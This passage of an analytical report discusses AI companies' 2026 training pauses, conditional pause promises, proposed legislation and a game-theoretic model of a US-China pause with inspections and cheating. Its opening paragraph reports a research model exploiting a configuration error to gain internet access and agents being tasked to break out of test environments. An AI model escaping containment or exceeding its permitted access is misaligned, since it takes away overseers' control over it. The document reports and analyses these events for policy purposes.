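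In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training after 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still pausing, so Fudenberg and Koh's problem of hidden development can arise even when nobody cheats.

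Anthropic's delay is different because no incident caused it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Amodei said he wanted the next generation to meet a higher standard of safety than Anthropic had reached. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the lost time.

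Rivals kept releasing models throughout. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count that NDTV cites, and the main American laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, the same month that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's haste. OpenAI itself launched GPT-6 Cyber in early November, the month Anthropic's delay began, according to a headline in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

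These releases are poor evidence that rivals ignore a pause. A model released in September had probably been in training for months, so it was unlikely to be a response to a pause that began that month. The counts also mix new flagships with minor variants. Detecting a reaction would require data on how much compute rivals put into capability research before and after each pause, which companies don't publish.

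The pauses were also short. They lasted eleven days or two weeks, while a model typically holds first place for seven weeks, so rivals had little reason to change their plans. Anthropic's delay is nearly seven weeks long, about a fifth of the Chinese lag. It is the first pause that could make a company lose its position, though nobody can yet tell whether it will.

The three pauses also don't prove that restraint spreads. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the columnist Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. Both companies had recently seen their own agents or a competitor's misbehave, so they may have become more careful because of those incidents rather than in response to each other.

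The evidence on whether pausing hurts a company is mixed. OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, Yicai reports. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent when it announced its own delay the same day, less than two weeks after it became a listed company. However, a broker issued its first recommendation to buy the shares that day and Anthropic joined a major share index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of pausing.

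In early December OpenAI is training again, and Anthropic's delay is still in effect. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Within hours of his announcement, OpenAI responded by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve, instead of a pause of its own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

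Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Separately, it would probably join a verified pause by other frontier developers.

These two conditions give rivals different incentives. If every company promised to pause only while it was well ahead, at most one company at a time would have to pause, and a follower could end that pause by narrowing the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, catching up makes both companies slow down. A promise to pause if others do is closer to that equilibrium, but someone has to check that the others have paused, and the promise leaves open who pauses first.

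It is also hard to hold a company to a promise that it will pause if its lead is large enough. Rivals keep their best unreleased models secret, so a company that wants to continue can decide in good faith that its lead is too small.

OpenAI's researchers want the industry to agree on common safety rules because they fear that careful companies will otherwise lose to competitors who ignore the risks. But competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

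Legislation would avoid that problem, and Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the period, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work. For the first 14 days after training, the company could not use the model for any capability research.

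A law like this would work like Gan's common rule, but much more mildly. American companies would slow together, so none would lose its place to another. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier and let the regulator set the threshold, so it isn't clear whether American open-weight developers would have to comply. The law would not cover Chinese companies.

### Why time runs out on an agreement between two countries

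In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a pause agreed between the United States and China, or any leader and follower. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, so neither loses ground while both comply. In his model of takeoff, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 per cent risk of global catastrophe, only slightly less than the 29 per cent for a pause by the leader alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, and one of 36 months leaves a risk of 2.3 per cent. All three figures assume that the danger ends if the first party to go through takeoff does so safely.

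Mutual restraint is difficult because both countries keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the more compute the follower has if it secretly resumes capability research, while the leader's frozen model becomes no harder to match.

| When the follower secretly resumes | Time it needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
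| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

This is how long the leader has to notice and respond. An observer who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change in the gap.

To find out how long both countries would keep to the agreement, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Each country therefore has a reason to cheat if it expects no timely response.

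Inspections uncover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ per month. If the other country has $w$ months to respond, it catches the cheat in time with probability $1-e^{-mw}$. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. With Gan's values, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because its expected payoff, $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2$, is then about 2.5, the same as the payoff from restraint.

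As $w$ shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 per cent takes more intensive inspections, which cost more. Neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed prices, that budget is enough as long as the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the inspections needed would cost more than a country gains by cooperating.

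| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower's initial catch-up time is 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
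| The follower's initial catch-up time is 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |

Verified safety research helps mutual restraint hold because it makes the world less dangerous when both countries comply. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections.

The last two rows, which describe followers that do more of their own research, are the most worrying. A catch-up time of 7 to 9 months fits the published evidence on compute better than 12 months does, and on Gan's other assumptions, an agreement with such a follower would last eight months at most. Halving the price of inspections would help a great deal, because the countries would then need a response time of only about 3.4 months instead of 6.9.

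An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would avoid this problem by keeping the catch-up time constant. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. A plan like the AI Futures Project's, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, seems to need a measure like these.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the prices of inspections are also illustrative. When he replaces his mild assumptions about risk with those of his takeoff model, in which a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the takeoff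 carries a 25 per cent risk instead, cooperation lasts only a few days, because the countries have less to gain from it.

There is also some reason to doubt the 32 per cent figure. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway would still get away with it about two times in three. A government worried about an irrational or overconfident rival would want much better odds and would have to spend more to get them. A successful breakout might also achieve less than Gan's values imply. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still completes the takeoff first, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

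### Developers outside the agreement

Gan's agreement is between two states, so it doesn't by itself bind developers anywhere else. If the United States and China both paused, a developer in some third country, perhaps an open-weight company such as Mistral in France, would limit how much delay the pause could achieve. Chips would keep getting cheaper for that company too.

The two governments could still slow such a developer down by stopping their own companies from publishing new weights and refusing to sell or rent chips to countries that didn't join. The lack of chips would hinder outsiders because training a model beyond the frozen frontier takes far more hardware than running one. But a pause that lasted until month 25 would give them 25 months to build on the last published models in data centres that inspectors had no right to enter.
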